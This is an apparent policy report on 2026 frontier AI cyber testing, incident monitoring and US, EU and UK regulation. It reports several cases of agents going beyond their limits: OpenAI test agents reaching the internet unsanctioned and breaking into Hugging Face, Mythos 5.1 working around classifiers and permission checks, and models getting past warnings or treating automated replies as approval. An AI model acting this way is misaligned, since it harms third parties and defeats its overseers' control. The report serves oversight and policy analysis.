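Instructions alone are still not enough. At an attack rate of 0.4% per run, 122 independent runs would have a 39% chance of including at least one attack (1 − 0.996^122).

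OpenAI got a similar result with the harness and standing instructions it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding them cut the rate at which a model attacked surrounding systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI had left both out of the July tests, along with the classifiers that block cyber requests.

Testers can remove a classifier that blocks exploits, because it hides the skill they want to measure, and still instruct the model to attack only the assigned target. That instruction should leave most of the skill measurable. It could lower a score if the model read it too broadly, but testers can check for that by running some tasks with and without it in a fully simulated environment.

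### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to stop before its agents reached Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights the warning signs in May and June. This timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
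| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
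| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because no monitoring covered the test itself. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test.

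OpenAI already had AI systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI has since improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so this is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic also report signs that newer models' reasoning is harder to monitor.

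An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent might keep working for an hour. OpenAI plans to shut down the most serious cases automatically, which would shorten that time but also interrupt more harmless work.

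OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company now requires monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol.

### Safeguards before anyone outside has the model

Rules that apply only at release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and blocked researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026).

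OpenAI used its two-week pause in some training to strengthen its research systems and extend monitoring. It prioritized safety research when moving work to the more secure systems.

OpenAI added several internal protections for Astra. It encrypts the model's checkpoints and limits who can open them, because anyone who copied those files could run the model without monitoring. A new version must pass alignment tests before employees can use it as a coding agent, and at first only a restricted group gets it. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra with tools, not just training and tests.

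Limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff using it under monitoring saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

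Anthropic also monitors its employees' use of new models. With Mythos 5.1, it found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, usually to finish the user's task. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but that could still mean up to 100 cases per million, which is a good reason to limit what an internal agent can access.

### Did the next model behave better?

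The best direct check is the honeypot test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. Without production safeguards, Sol targeted the forbidden system in 56% of runs (55.4% in the later system card), and Astra never did.

OpenAI penalized cheating on other tasks when training Astra but did not train it on traps built for this test, so the result is some evidence that the training carried over to an unfamiliar situation. But OpenAI points out that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard puzzles, and that finding no attacks does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. The test also left out the usual cyber safeguards, so Sol's 56% does not describe normal use. Astra often reasoned about whether its task was deliberately impossible, which may have made it more cautious than it would be in ordinary work.

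Other tests showed improved but imperfect behaviour. When a simulated workplace system warned a model that an action was off limits, Sol looked for a way around the warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations were low-stakes. Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulated attacks is more worrying. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognizing that no person had replied. An agent that treats an automatic reply as approval needs a technical barrier as well as good instructions.

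The summer's incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low in June to low in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests made the company less certain. Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, so the higher rating does not mean that Anthropic found the new model worse.

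## Outside testing and government powers

Anthropic set that rating itself, just as OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical and then that its safeguards were good enough for a launch. People outside a company can check such decisions only if the company lets them test the model or the law gives them some power over it. In 2026 most outside testing still depended on voluntary agreements, and the US government's strongest action of the year probably rested on an export law written for other purposes.

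### How outside testers get a model

No British or American law requires a developer to give testers a model before release, so the UK's AISI gets early access by agreement. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't depend on developers for income. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, which let it compare Mythos Preview with older models on equal terms.

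CAISI, the American testing body, works in a similar way. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI first signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, and some tests can take place in classified settings. The announcement doesn't list the models or the findings, so outsiders can't tell how often CAISI found a problem or whether any developer changed a launch because of one.

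After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised government testers more support for models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It will give them early access to each model and its safeguards, lend them technical staff and supply computing power. This support helps a small agency run large tests, but it makes the agency more dependent on the company it is checking.

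Private testers have less security. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Irregular is a business, and it ran its Astra tests in cooperation with OpenAI. Testers often have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, while a METR time-horizon estimate takes at least a week. Developers can also control what testers publish, as with METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers would not know if a developer had blocked a post. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are easier to check because anyone can download and test them.

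### What Mythos Preview showed about outside checks

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, only its partners and chosen testers had access to the model, so neither university laboratories nor critics could try to reproduce its benchmark scores. Stephenson Harwood recounts that the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results. AISI's tests and the two academic exploit benchmarks later gave the public better evidence than either side's assertions, but they were possible only because Anthropic had given those testers access.

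The test results also went out of date quickly. AISI describes its first round as pre-deployment testing. It then received a newer checkpoint, which did much better on the simulated networks. AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". A regulator that relied on the first report would have underestimated the capabilities of the model that partners were using.

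As a simple partial remedy, a developer could give testers a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoint they receive and publish the fingerprint of the version it releases. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it reveals nothing about the weights. If the two fingerprints differ, testers would know that their results may be out of date and could repeat a small set of hard tasks. Comparing fingerprints would not detect a change in the harness or the token budget, either of which can also raise a model's cyber performance.

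### What the law requires in Europe, California and New York

Three laws impose duties on frontier developers in general, and none sets a benchmark score that triggers action. The table gives their main terms as of December 2026.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
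| Computing used in training that brings a model in | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of a jump in cyber skill | Signatories of the code must assess it and update their report | Depends on the company's own framework | Depends on the company's own framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
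| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Largest fine | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, but no approval needed in advance | No | No |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its computing threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because notification depends on the size of the training run, a jump in scores that came from a better training method would not trigger a new notice. Every model discussed here is probably far above the threshold already.

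The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, describes these duties in more detail and names cyberattack as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. If later evidence undermines the case that the risk is acceptable, the company must update the report. If Mythos Preview had been on the European market, the stronger checkpoint would have been a good reason to update its report.

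Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It does not license models in advance, so in practice a release in Europe would be delayed either by the company's own assessment or by unusually quick action from the Commission.

California relies more on disclosure. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must release a report with each new frontier model. The developer must state in the report how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require it to use any. Catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

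*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It presents this as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. It recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation and ensure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's 13 authors has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports.

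The concern about incidents is justified, because SB 53 defines them narrowly. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the agents were taking a test of exploit-building. A lawyer could reasonably argue that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in to California.

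New York's law is similar, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

Europe can also impose much larger fines than California. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

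### The June order

The US government became closely involved with frontier releases because of Mythos Preview. Within days of the model's announcement, the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair reportedly called in the heads of major banks to discuss it, according to Stephenson Harwood. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

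President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, after withdrawing an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the US less competitive (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order set the limit at 30 days.

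The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to build a classified test of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". This is the closest thing in American policy to a rule triggered by a jump in cyber skill, but taking part is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit.

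The government's 30 days come before other trusted partners get access, so they could delay defenders as well as the public. In the earlier example, half of users had a fix 145 days after a partner got the model, about 35 days before an equally capable open-weight model arrived. If the government had kept the model for 30 days first and open-weight developers had not slowed down, that margin would have shrunk to about five days. Under the 90-day draft, half of users would not have had the fix until about 55 days after the open-weight model arrived. Agencies could recover some of that time by searching for flaws themselves, and the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

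The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of companies took part in the discussions, and smaller and open-source developers worry that rules written this way could entrench closed models. The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that let it test Mythos Preview.

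### The Fable 5 shutdown

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used a different power to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the US, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then took both models offline. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the ban the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

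The dispute is over how dangerous the Amazon bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same, and that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account is more specific and easier to check, since several of the weaker models it names are on public sale. But CAISI's conclusion is reported here by Anthropic, and the government has not published the order or its evidence.

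The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters for chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, the government may have no tool except private, one-off orders.

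Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests that Anthropic needed permission, although the system has no mandatory licences. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol for two weeks at the government's request. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had described the June order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications, and Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Developers that have seen a competitor lose its main product for 19 days will probably feel pressure to comply with government requests.

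### The October task force

In late September the heads of AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says six frontier developers are part of the arrangement and the government may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

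On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, the group did not discuss any new laws or rules, but it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The Pentagon official is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.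 The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", though none of the published plans specifies the penalty.

The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An auditor with full access could check much more than a tester with three days and a checkpoint. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one it finds too critical. Financial auditing has the same problem, which countries address through licensing, inspections and legal liability for auditors. None of these yet exists in a developed form for AI.

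### Britain's plan

AISI is among the most experienced government testers, but it has no legal right to demand a model. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

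Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for that order, because the most important companies are American and could keep a model out of Britain to avoid a purely British rule. But an agreement on principles would not by itself give AISI access to any model checkpoints, and G20 negotiations could easily take longer than several generations of models.

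### Should testing before release be mandatory?

The best argument for voluntary testing is speed. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* reports supporters' view that a scheme that runs now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late. Voluntary testers can also change their methods whenever a benchmark saturates, while a law that named Cybench in 2025 would already be useless. Companies may share more with a tester that can't punish them. The White House also worries about competition with China, since delaying every American model by a month would not slow Chinese ones.

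Supporters of binding rules reply that a voluntary scheme is weakest with developers that would rather not take part, which are the ones it most needs to cover. Anthropic, one of these supporters, wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, partly because a careful company otherwise bears costs that its rivals avoid. Anthropic would also benefit from rules that it already meets and that a newcomer may struggle to afford. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". That objection applies to the secret American framework as much as to the companies, since the public can't see the test, the threshold or the result.

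Congress now has three bills that would make testing compulsory. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before any advanced model's release, with independent organizations doing the checks.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
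- The SAFE AI Act, a draft and the only one with support from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months. Supporters of voluntary testing are therefore right that the delay is a problem, but a law can include emergency powers and let the regulator choose the tests.

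The June shutdown also weakens the claim that the US has avoided compulsion. The government can already stop a release, and it did so without published criteria, a deadline or an obvious way to appeal. A statute would constrain officials as well as companies if it set out who tests a model, for how long and on what grounds the government can block it. The stronger worry is that regulators may lack the competence to judge the risks. A regulator that misjudged a minor jailbreak could keep a useful model from defenders for months, so a mandatory test should have a short fixed deadline and require the government to give reasons, in confidence if necessary.

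### Use inside the company

A mandatory test before release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The June order has the same gap, because the government's 30 days are tied to a planned release to partners. The EU's rules mostly apply when a company puts a model on the market, although signatories of the code have also promised to manage risk during development.

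SB 53 goes a little further by making large developers send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That is slow compared with the events of July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after reaching the internet. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The government would learn from this which companies had handed important research to their models, but not whether a particular model was safe to use.

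Only the SAFE AI Act would require a test before internal use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and set a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Companies save many checkpoints during training, and testing each one would be impractical. A workable rule might require one test when a checkpoint first gets tools and access to the company's network, and another when scores on a short set of hard cyber tasks rise sharply. Evaluators working inside the company could run both tests within days, but each additional person with access to the model increases the risk of theft, and the evaluators would need the same monitoring as staff.
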